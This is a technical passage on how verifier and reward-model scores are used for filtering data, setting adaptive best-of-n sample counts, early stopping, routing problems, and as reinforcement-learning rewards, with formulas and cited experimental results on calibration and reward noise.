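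Keeping only the highest-scoring solution to each problem is unaffected by shifts in scores between problems, and it stops easy problems from dominating the data. But it keeps a wrong solution for every problem the generator never solves. A developer can add a threshold and discard the top solution if it scores below it, but the threshold again needs scores that are comparable between problems.

A threshold that is strict on one dataset can be loose on another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold for each of six reward models so that it kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer dataset. On the other half, the same thresholds kept 26–35%. On the related HelpSteer2 dataset, five of the six kept 46–60%. Some of the extra responses may have been good enough to keep, since the two datasets differ in where their responses came from. A developer who wants a fixed amount of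 data can keep a fixed fraction instead, but this lowers the standard on a poor batch.

It is less clear how much a better filter improves the trained model. In a preliminary comparison, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned some models on data selected by raw scores and others on data selected after subtracting each prompt's average score. They found no difference between the resulting models, even though the raw scores had selected better-rated responses.

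## Deciding how many answers to draw

Best-of-n and voting don't specify how many answers to draw. Sixty-four samples are more than needed for a problem that the generator solves nine times in ten, and may be too few for one that it solves once in a hundred. An adaptive system chooses the number separately for each problem. One design estimates the generator's chance of success before drawing any answers and calculates the number from that estimate. The other draws answers until one scores well enough. The first design needs an accurate probability for each problem, while the second can use a score that isn't a probability.

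### The sample-count formula

If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a batch of n contains a correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as in best-of-n. For this to reach a target C, (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 1 − C, or n log(1 − p) ≤ log(1 − C). Dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

n ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

Park and colleagues put a verifier's score in place of p, round up, and cap the result at a maximum budget. With C = 0.99, the formula gives:

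| Chance of success p | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples needed | 1 | 2 | 7 | 21 | 44 | 64 | 459 |

If a system aims for a 99% chance of drawing at least one correct answer, and the verifier's score is 0.9 when the true chance that a sample is correct is 0.2, the system draws 2 samples when it needs 21. Those 2 include a correct answer only 36% of the time. If the score is 0.2 and the true chance is 0.9, the system draws 19 more samples than it needs but loses no accuracy. With a cap of 64 samples, errors don't matter when the score and the true chance are both below 0.07, because the system draws 64 either way.

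Scores that rank the problems correctly by difficulty are therefore not enough, but full calibration isn't strictly necessary if the operator can tune C on labelled problems. When log(1 − score) is too large by the same factor on every problem, a stricter C corrects the error exactly, because the formula uses only the ratio of the two logarithms.

However, a verifier that is calibrated on average can still leave the system well short of its target. Suppose it gives a score of 0.5 to two equally common kinds of problem, one with p = 0.9 and one with p = 0.1. The score is calibrated, and a system that uses it as p will draw 7 samples to reach a 99% success rate. Those samples almost always include a correct answer on the easy problems, but only 52% of the time on the hard ones. The average is 76%. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, avoid this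 by estimating a range of possible values of p and averaging 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over them, which here gives 38 samples. Park and colleagues use a cautious estimate, the 10% quantile, which the true p should exceed on about 90% of problems. If the true p does exceed it that often, they can guarantee a success rate of 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%, given an unlimited budget and a verifier that always picks a correct answer when there is one.

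The formula also requires p to be the same for every attempt. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this excludes methods in which later attempts build on earlier ones, such as repairing code after it fails.

### Raw and recalibrated scores on maths problems

Park and colleagues tested the rule with six generators of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on MATH500 and on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The target was 0.99 and the cap was 64 samples. One version of the rule set the number of samples from the raw score of a Qwen PRM, and the other used the 10% quantile from a recalibrated version of that PRM. Both used the raw score to pick the final answer, since that choice depends only on how the answers rank. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in per cent. The two R1 models are versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1,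 a reasoning model.

| Generator | One sample | 64 samples | Adaptive, raw | Adaptive, recalibrated | Budget used, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 62.2 | 36% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7 | 76.6 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 23% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3 | 82.4 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 34% |
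| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 31% |

With raw scores, the rule drew an average of 1.04 samples for every generator, so accuracy fell to that of a single sample. With recalibrated scores, accuracy came within about two points of that of the full budget, using between a quarter and two thirds as many samples. Some of that saving may not come from adapting to the problem. A fixed budget of 41 samples would match the rule's average for Llama-3.2-1B, and might also have lost little accuracy. The rule did adapt, though, drawing about four times as many samples on the hardest of MATH500's five levels as on the easiest.

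On AIME, raw scores again gave roughly single-sample accuracy, while recalibrated scores used 91–100% of the budget, saving almost nothing. R1-Qwen-7B reached 18.0% accuracy with 96% of the budget and 26.7% with all of it, while Qwen-2.5-7B reached 18.9% with 91% of the budget and 11.7% with all of it. Such small differences in budget can't plausibly explain gaps of seven to nine points in opposite directions, so most of the variation is probably noise from having only 60 problems.

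### Miscalibration or misuse

Park and colleagues conclude that adaptive sampling needs a well-calibrated PRM. The raw scores were certainly far too high to be read as probabilities of success. The rule draws a single sample only if the score is at least 0.99, and it drew an average of 1.04 samples per problem on MATH500, so at least 96% of the problems had such a score.

But the system reads this score before the generator has written anything. Developers train PRMs on labelled solution steps, and here there is no step to judge. If a PRM checks only for mistakes so far, a score near 1 is correct, because a blank solution contains none. The error is to treat that score as the probability that the generator will eventually succeed. The score also can't depend on the generator, since the PRM receives only the problem. No single number could be right for both Llama-3.2-1B, which solves 23% of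 MATH500, and Qwen-2.5-7B, which solves 80%.

Ma and colleagues repeated the test with the same PRM, varying the target C from 0.5 to 0.999. With raw scores, the number of samples hardly changed and accuracy stayed flat, because nearly all the scores lay in the same narrow range. They conclude that the raw scores are not useful for allocating samples. The two studies share an author, Greenewald, so this is not a fully independent check.

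Correcting only the scale of a nearly constant score is unlikely to fix this. For Llama-3.2-1B, calibrating a constant score would set it to the model's average success rate, and the formula would then give about 18 samples for every problem, easy or hard. The recalibrated versions vary the budget because they contain more information. Both teams trained them on each generator's measured success rates, using what the PRM computes internally about a problem as well as its final score. The experiment therefore shows that this raw score can't be used directly in the formula, but it doesn't separate the effect of a bad scale from that of missing information.

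Results with another PRM, Math-Shepherd, also suggest that the collapse to one sample was specific to the Qwen PRM. Using Math-Shepherd's raw scores led to about 5.5 samples per problem on MATH500. For Llama-3.2-1B, this gave an accuracy of 32.1%, compared with 36.3% using recalibrated scores and 38.0% using all 64 samples. But for both Qwen-2.5 generators, the raw scores gave accuracy about a point higher than the recalibrated ones, with fewer samples. A cleaner test of calibration would start with accurate estimates of p, distort their scale while keeping their order, and measure how much the distortion reduces accuracy or increases computation.

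### Adapting the width of a beam search

In beam search, the PRM scores partial solutions, which is closer to what developers train it for. Park and colleagues tried two ways of narrowing a search that keeps 8 partial solutions and writes 8 continuations of each. The first keeps all 8 partial solutions but writes fewer continuations of each. To set that number, it puts the lowest cautious estimate among the 8 into the formula and divides the result by 8. The second always writes 8 continuations of each but keeps only as many partial solutions as it needs to reach the target.

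On MATH500, writing fewer continuations took 37–99% of the full search's computation. Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points with any generator and sometimes rose a lot. R1-Llama-8B, for example, went from 70.2% to 85.4% with 40% of the computation. Keeping fewer partial solutions took less computation, but accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.2 points with four of the six generators. The AIME results were mixed. With fewer continuations, R1-Qwen-7B rose from 13.3% to 31.7%, while Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 21.7% to 18.3%.

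The large gains are puzzling because, under the formula's assumptions, extra samples can never hurt. Each figure comes from a single run, and the search ranked partial solutions only every five steps to save time. All the adaptive searches used recalibrated scores, so these results don't show whether raw scores would have failed as they did for best-of-n.

### Drawing a correct answer and failing to pick it

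The formula counts a problem as solved once the batch contains a correct answer. Iyengar derives what happens if the verifier accepts a share T of correct answers and F of wrong ones, and the system returns a random accepted answer. Each sample is correct and accepted with probability a = Tp, and accepted at all with probability s = Tp + F(1 − p). With n samples,

accuracy = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

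The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct. With p = 0.2, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, a/s is 69%. The 21 samples contain a correct answer 99% of the time, but the system returns one only 69% of the time. With ten samples it returns a correct answer 66% of the time, so the other eleven add three percentage points.

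When the verifier is worse, a more accurate sample count can make the final answers less accurate. Park and colleagues also tested ReasonEval, a PRM that is poor at choosing between finished answers. With R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 75.6% with one sample and 62.8% with the best of 64. Setting the sample count from the raw scores led to about 5 samples and 71.9% accuracy, while the recalibrated scores led to about 11 samples and 70.2%. The raw scores' overconfidence helped here because drawing fewer samples gave the verifier fewer chances to pick a wrong answer.

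### Stopping at a good score

A system that draws answers until one scores above a threshold doesn't need an estimate of p in advance. It draws more on hard problems because fewer answers pass. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 again, it needs an average of 1.4 draws if p is 0.8, 3.8 if p is 0.2 and 7.1 if p is 0.05. But the share of accepted answers that are correct, a/s, falls from 97% when p is 0.8 to 32% when p is 0.05.

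As with abstention, if the threshold is tuned, the scores must be comparable between problems but don't have to be calibrated. Korman shows this with the log-probability verifier from the best-of-n experiments, whose score isn't a probability of correctness. The system returned the first answer that scored above a threshold. The alternative was to stop when the most common answer led every other by a set number of votes.

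| Average draws (approximate) | Countdown, verifier | Countdown, vote lead | GSM8K, verifier | GSM8K, vote lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 60.6% | 74.7% | 69.4% |
| 4 | 96.2% | 66.7% | 75.2% | 74.6% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 74.0% | 76.2% | 75.6% |
| 32 | 96.9% | 75.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% |

On Countdown, four draws were almost as good as 32. On GSM8K, the verifier's advantage was clear only at an average of two draws, where it helps that the verifier can stop after one answer, while a lead of m votes requires at least m answers. Korman set the thresholds to match each average number of draws instead of fixing them in advance, and again counted only problems with both correct and incorrect answers. Leaving out the other problems affects the measured number of draws, because a system can use all its allowed draws on a problem the generator never solves.

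Iyengar's simulations on programming-contest problems included such cases, and the savings were smaller. Stopping at the first program that passed the public tests saved 5–25% of the budget with almost no loss of accuracy. The right threshold also depends on how many attempts remain. On real software issues, requiring a verifier score of at least 0.5 from a coding agent's only attempt cut its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's planner used no threshold for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter threshold for four or more.

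An operator can also derive the threshold from the smallest expected improvement that justifies another draw. If the best score so far is z and a new answer scores R, the draw improves the best score by max(R − z, 0). The expected improvement falls as z rises, and the system should stop once that improvement is below the minimum. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) explain in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that a fixed threshold is equivalent to a fixed minimum when the distribution of scores is known. That distribution differs between problems, so several methods estimate it from the answers drawn so far. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) fits a curve to the scores above the median and stops when the best one passes a cautious limit. *BEACON* (2025) subtracts the mean of a problem's scores and divides by their spread, so adding a constant to all of them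 does not affect when it stops. Stretching the scores still leads to more draws, because each improvement is then larger relative to the minimum.

Jacobson and colleagues discard the original scale by replacing each score with the share of the generator's answers to the same problem that would score lower. This solves a problem with preference-trained reward models, whose scores can shift from prompt to prompt. On the new scale, one more draw improves a best value of u by (1 − u)²/2 on average, so a system that stops when the expected improvement falls to 0.005 will stop once u reaches 0.9. By definition, one answer in ten is above 0.9 on every problem. If the system knows the distribution exactly, it therefore makes ten draws on average whether the problem is easy or hopeless, and the number varies only by luck. Jacobson and colleagues note that scores for correctness should therefore keep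 their original scale if the aim is average accuracy.

### Sending hard problems to a stronger model

A rule that aims for the same success rate on every problem draws the most samples for the problems it is least likely to solve. If p is 0.001, 64 samples have only a 6% chance of including a correct answer. Each sample may also take more compute than usual, since *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that outputs were longer on problems with lower success rates. Park and colleagues suggest that a system could abstain on such problems or pass them to a stronger model.

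The sample-count formula shows when passing a problem on is cheaper. Suppose a stronger model succeeds with probability q and costs k times as much per sample. Ignoring rounding, the weaker model needs log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) samples and the stronger one log(1 − C)/log(1 − q), each costing k. The target cancels, and the stronger model is cheaper if

p < 1 − (1 − q)^(1/k).

With q = 0.6 and k = 8, the system should send a problem to the stronger model when p is below 0.11. If q is only 0.2, the cutoff falls to 0.03. Routing therefore requires both models' chances of success on the same problem. Using the stronger model's average success rate instead would send it too many problems, because models tend to fail together. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual maths problems were correlated at 0.80. Mixing the two gained 1.6 points, compared with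 the 5 predicted by assuming independent failures.

Iyengar also simulated a system that could switch between three generators on the programming problems. After each rejected program, it updated its estimates of every generator's chances and chose the one most likely to produce an accepted, correct program per unit of cost. Compared with stopping early and keeping a fixed mix of generators, switching gained 0.66 points at one small budget, but the average gain was only 0.19 points and not statistically significant. None of the generators could solve most of these problems, so there was little to gain by switching. The system also learned only from accept-or-reject verdicts, so the simulation doesn't show whether a calibrated score would route problems better.

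## Using verifier scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses a verifier's scores to train the generator, which this literature calls the policy. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The size and even the direction of an update can depend on how far apart the scores are, whereas best-of-n depends only on which score is highest.

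### What group normalisation cancels

For G responses y₁, …, y_G to a prompt x, the policy-gradient update is

Δθ = η × (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, η is the learning rate and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy writes yᵢ. The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. The advantage Aᵢ sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative advantage makes the response less probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, computes advantages from the rewards r₁, …, r_G of the group:

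Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ is their mean, σ their standard deviation and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If every reward r for a prompt becomes ar + b, with a positive, the mean becomes ar̄ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so the advantages stay the same apart from the effect of ε. This holds even if a and b differ from prompt to prompt. The shifts in score that preference training does not determine can therefore ruin an acceptance threshold shared across prompts, but they do not change the advantages.

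Nonlinear changes to the scores alter the advantages, even if they keep the scores in the same order. The table shows the advantages for four responses under several transformations of the score s.

| Score s | From s | From 0.5s + 0.4 | From √s | From s² | From pass/fail at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.49 | −1.49 | −1.60 | −1.20 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.09 | −0.09 | +0.09 | −0.37 | −1 |
| 0.6 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.38 | +0.01 | +1 |
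| 0.9 | +1.31 | +1.31 | +1.13 | +1.56 | +1 |

The mean score is 0.525, so the response scored 0.5 is slightly below average and the update makes it less probable. If the rewards are the square roots of the scores, the mean is 0.687 and this response gets 0.707, so the update makes it more probable. If a policy could train indefinitely and give all its probability to a single response per prompt, every strictly increasing transformation would lead it to the same top-scoring response. Real training stops long before that, and the policy uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so the final policy depends on the updates made along the way.

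Dividing by the standard deviation also has the drawback of magnifying trivial differences between scores. Scores of 0.501, 0.505, 0.506 and 0.509 produce the same advantages as the four in the table, so the policy gets a full-sized update even if the four responses are equally good. Dr. GRPO, a variant, subtracts the mean but skips the division. RLOO, an older method, subtracts the average reward of the other responses and doesn't divide either. With both methods, adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores still has no effect on the gradient, but multiplying them by ten makes it ten times larger.

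### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Developers often penalise the policy for moving too far from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this training. The objective is then the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, give the form of the best policy for this objective:

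π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

The best policy depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. For example, if the reference policy generates the four responses in the table equally often and β is 0.5, the best policy generates the top-scoring one 45% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 9% of the time. Doubling the rewards changes these figures to 65% and 3%.

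Tuning β for a particular verifier therefore also corrects for the overall scale of its scores, but not for a nonlinear distortion or a scale that differs between prompts. GRPO removes the scale before applying the penalty, so doubling the rewards has no effect. The exponent becomes r/(βσ), which makes the penalty weakest, relative to differences in the raw scores, on prompts where those scores vary least.

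### Are calibrated scores good rewards?

If a verifier is calibrated on the policy's responses, its average score equals the fraction that are correct. Raising the score may not raise accuracy by the same amount, because the gradient depends on which responses get high scores, and calibration doesn't determine which ones do.

Let Y be the correctness label of a response and f its score. The expected gradient is E[Y ∇ log π] with perfect labels and E[f ∇ log π] with scores, so the bias is

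E[(f − Y) ∇ log π].

Calibration makes f − Y average zero among responses with the same score. The bias vanishes only under the much stronger condition that f − Y is also uncorrelated with every change the policy could make to its responses.

Suppose that 40% of a policy's responses to a problem are well written and correct, 10% are well written and wrong, 10% are badly written and correct, and 40% are badly written and wrong. The verifier scores only the writing, giving well-written responses 0.8 and the rest 0.2. It is calibrated, because 80% of the well-written responses and 20% of the others are correct. GRPO gives the well-written wrong responses an advantage of +1 and the badly written correct ones an advantage of −1. If the policy learns to write everything well without getting better at the problem, the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while accuracy stays at 50%. With perfect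 labels as rewards, the gradient towards better writing alone would have been zero.

A calibrated verifier can also provide no signal. The two-value verifier gives every answer to a problem the same score, so all the advantages are zero. Conversely, a verifier that gives 0.95 to every correct response and 0.90 to every wrong one is badly calibrated on most problems, but GRPO computes the same advantages from its scores as from perfect labels.

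The bias would disappear if each score equalled the probability that the particular response is correct. Because a finished answer is either right or wrong, every score would have to be exactly 1 or 0, which would require a perfect verifier. A partial solution can have an intermediate probability of leading to a correct answer, but that probability changes as the policy improves.

GRPO also discards some of the information that calibration adds. If the two responses in a group have calibrated scores of 0.50 and 0.52, the small gap correctly indicates little reason to prefer either one. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes this gap count as much as one between 0.1 and 0.9. Dr. GRPO and RLOO skip this division, so larger gaps still count for more.

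*InfAlign* uses "reward calibration" in another sense. Balashankar and colleagues replace a response's score with the probability that it beats a random response from the reference policy to the same prompt, counting a tie as half. If the reference policy writes only the four responses in the table, equally often, their calibrated rewards are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Taking square roots of the original scores first would make no difference, because only the order matters. This removes the problem of scale, but the calibrated reward doesn't measure the chance that a response is correct. On a problem that the policy always gets wrong, the best wrong answer gets a reward near 1.

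The method then transforms these rewards to suit how people will use the trained model. If they will sample from it once, the calibrated reward needs no further change to maximise how often the model beats the reference policy, subject to the KL penalty. If they will use best-of-n, a different transformation works better. Balashankar and colleagues report gains of up to 3–8% in how often the trained model wins when both it and the reference policy use best-of-n. The best scale for a verifier's scores may therefore depend on whether the trained model will be sampled once or many times.

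### Rewards that barely differ

A reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can still train a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that learning is slow if the rewards have low variance over the responses the policy is likely to write. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is this variance at the start of training, averaged over prompts. Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. Low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot quickly grow.

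The result applies to the true reward as well as the reward used in training. Razin and colleagues also construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate one ranks most pairs wrongly but gives one good response a far higher reward than any other. In best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

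In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other responses. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but reduced the differences between its scores. Before comparing variances, they put all the reward models' scores on a common scale. Accuracy here is the share of pairs of the policy's own responses that a reward model ranks correctly.

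| Reward | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the learned reward models stopped helping sooner than the true reward did and could start to do harm.

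Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because there were only six models and Razin and colleagues had built one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. High variance isn't sufficient either. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another.

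Calibration helps interpret a low variance in a verifier's scores. If the verifier is calibrated on a problem, the variance of its scores on that problem equals their resolution in the Brier score, so a low variance means that the verifier can hardly tell the responses apart. If it isn't calibrated, its scores may just be squeezed together, and stretching them would help. GRPO stretches the scores for each prompt, but this can't help if the only response with a clearly higher score is so rare that it doesn't appear in the group.

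Rescaling a reward may do little to improve training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write faster programs by rewarding short running times as well as correctness. They counted a program as a success if it was correct and ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions. The simplest version of the reward raised the success rate by only 0.6 points over a reward for correctness alone, whatever range they mapped the running times to.

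The running-time measurements contained too little information to rank programs reliably. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so small delays could decide which program looked faster. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on the machines that also handled training, a program's rank among human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. They then wrote longer tests, ran programs on separate machines and changed how the reward combined speed with correctness. Compared with training for correctness alone, the best settings raised the share of programs that were correct and in the faster half from 18.0% to 31.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.7% to 50.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. These rewards were based on measured running times rather than a verifier's estimates, but the same limit applies to a verifier that can't separate the responses.

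### Pass/fail rewards and the signal factor J

Many systems convert the score to a reward of 1 if it reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The verifier's scale then affects the reward only by determining which responses reach the threshold. Let F again be the false-positive rate, and let M be the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that get a reward of 0. Suppose for now that errors are random, with a probability that depends only on whether the response is correct.

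If a share p of the responses is correct, the average reward is p(1 − M) + (1 − p)F. With J = 1 − F − M, this equals F + Jp. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of response gives

correct: (1 − M) − (F + Jp) = J(1 − p),

wrong: F − (F + Jp) = −Jp.

A perfect verifier would give 1 − p and −p, so the errors multiply both values by J, which is known as Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses at the same rate. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones, which reverses the direction of learning.

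If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, the errors have a further effect, because they change that as well. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the remaining signal is then

J × √(p(1 − p)) / √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ = F + Jp.

The table applies this to the two thresholds used earlier for filtering training data. The strict threshold accepts 90% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, and the loose one accepts 98% and 30%.

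| Share correct | Signal left, strict | Signal left, loose |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Any, without dividing (J) | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The loose threshold is most harmful on hard problems, where almost all the responses it accepts are wrong and these false positives inflate the standard deviation. On easy problems, the loose threshold works slightly better than the strict threshold.

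Calibration can help to choose the threshold. J is largest when the verifier accepts exactly the scores that are more common among correct responses than among wrong ones. If the scores are calibrated on the problem, Bayes' rule implies that these are the scores above p, the share of responses that are correct. The best threshold for J is therefore 0.2 on a problem that the policy solves 20% of the time and 0.8 on one that it solves 80% of the time, so any single threshold will be wrong for most problems.

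### Whether noise only slows learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether verifier errors change only the speed of learning or also where it ends. They treat a prompt as a choice between correct and wrong responses and let the update steps become infinitely small. The share of correct responses then changes at the rate

dp/dt = η × (J/√(μ(1 − μ))) × p²(1 − p)².

When p is between 0 and 1, every factor on the right side of the equation except J is positive. So if J is positive, p rises towards 1, however noisy the rewards are. If J is zero, p doesn't change on average, and if J is negative, p falls towards 0. A prompt that the policy never solves stays unsolved, because there is no correct response to reinforce.

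False negatives can slow training greatly even if the endpoint is the same. Without them, the share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With any false negatives, it falls only in proportion to 1/t, because correct responses continue to get different rewards. Cutting the share of wrong responses to a tenth then takes about ten times the training time, rather than about three times.

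Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards used to train Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But training lasted only two epochs, and runs with added errors didn't reach the accuracy of runs without them. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, that accuracy at J = 0.3 was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without added errors.

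Dividing by the standard deviation would explain a difference in this direction. For example, F = 0.1 with M = 0.6 (mostly false negatives) and F = 0.6 with M = 0.1 (mostly false positives) both give J = 0.3. If 15% of programs are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.35 in the first case and 0.48 in the second, so the signal is about a quarter weaker in the second case.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses with Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. Their usual form of noise reversed all the test results for a group of responses with probability q. This reverses every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is (1 − 2q) times the clean one. Averaged over two late evaluations, the reward on held-out problems was within 1 point of the clean run's 0.890 for every q up to 20%, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and substantially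 lower at 40% and above. There were only 90 held-out problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

At the same error rate, noise that affected individual responses did more harm than noise that affected whole groups. With q = 10%, the best reward was 0.864 for individual noise, 0.891 for group noise, and 0.900 without noise, though the 0.864 comes from only two runs. J is 0.8 in both noisy cases. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct. The clean advantages are zero, and they stay zero if the verifier reverses all eight labels. If it wrongly rejects one response, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. These errors cancel on average, but they make the updates much noisier.

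The effect of reward noise also depends on the policy being trained. Gupta and Joshi describe a study led by Lv in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning in that case.

### Why final accuracy can be lower

Some of the losses occur because the training budget is fixed, so a policy that learns more slowly ends training further from the accuracy it could eventually reach. A KL penalty can also lower that eventual accuracy. If the verifier's errors are random, the expected reward is F for a wrong response and F + J for a correct one. F cancels in the formula for the best policy, whose odds of a correct response are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(J/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

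Suppose the reference policy is right 20% of the time and β is 0.2. The best policy is right 97% of the time with perfect rewards, 75% with J = 0.5, and 53% with J = 0.3. Further training would not raise the lower figures, because the weaker reward no longer outweighs the penalty for moving so far from the reference policy. Multiplying β by J restores the 97%. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that imperfect rewards also strictly lower the final success rate in GRPO when β is fixed. This doesn't conflict with the result of Rad and colleagues, whose basic analysis leaves out the penalty.

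El Mansouri and colleagues trained two small models on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO, introducing random errors into the rewards at known rates. In the corrected runs, they adjusted the rewards for those rates.

| J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
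| 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

Accuracy falls steadily as J falls, but the size of the loss depends on the model. On the harder MATH problems, J = 0.3 cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 52.2% to 24.9% but left Llama-3.2-3B's almost unchanged. Gupta and Joshi point out that these experiments ran for a fixed number of epochs with a KL penalty but without clipping, which usually limits how far one update can change a response's probability. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the accuracy of the noisy run by about 6 points, so part of the loss may come from the training setup.

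### Why a constant noise correction cancels

If F and M are known, one can replace the observed reward r with

r̂ = (r − F)/J.

The average of r̂ is (1 − M − F)/J = 1 for correct responses and (F − F)/J = 0 for wrong ones, so r̂ is an unbiased estimate of the true label. But if F and M are the same for all responses to a prompt, GRPO computes the same advantages from r̂ as from r. Because r̂ is a linear function of r, subtracting the group mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1/J.

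El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this by estimating what the standard deviation would have been without noise and dividing by that. In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the factor 1/J remains. With one pair of rates for the whole dataset, the correction amounts to multiplying every reward by 1/J, which has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by J. This scaling may explain much of the benefit, as well as how the corrected Llama model beat the run with perfect rewards, which a better estimate of the labels couldn't do on its own. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. An uncorrected run with a smaller β would help decide between these explanations.

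Their GRPO results also give an idea of how much accuracy varies by chance. With two real reward models, they compared three versions on GSM8K:

| Reward model | No correction | Linear correction only | With noise-free standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

They read the lower figure of 72.8% as evidence that correcting only the mean does harm. But the linear correction leaves the advantages unchanged, so the first two columns should differ only by chance and small numerical effects. The 3.7-point gap between them is therefore a rough measure of the variation between runs, and it is larger than the gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points in the last column.

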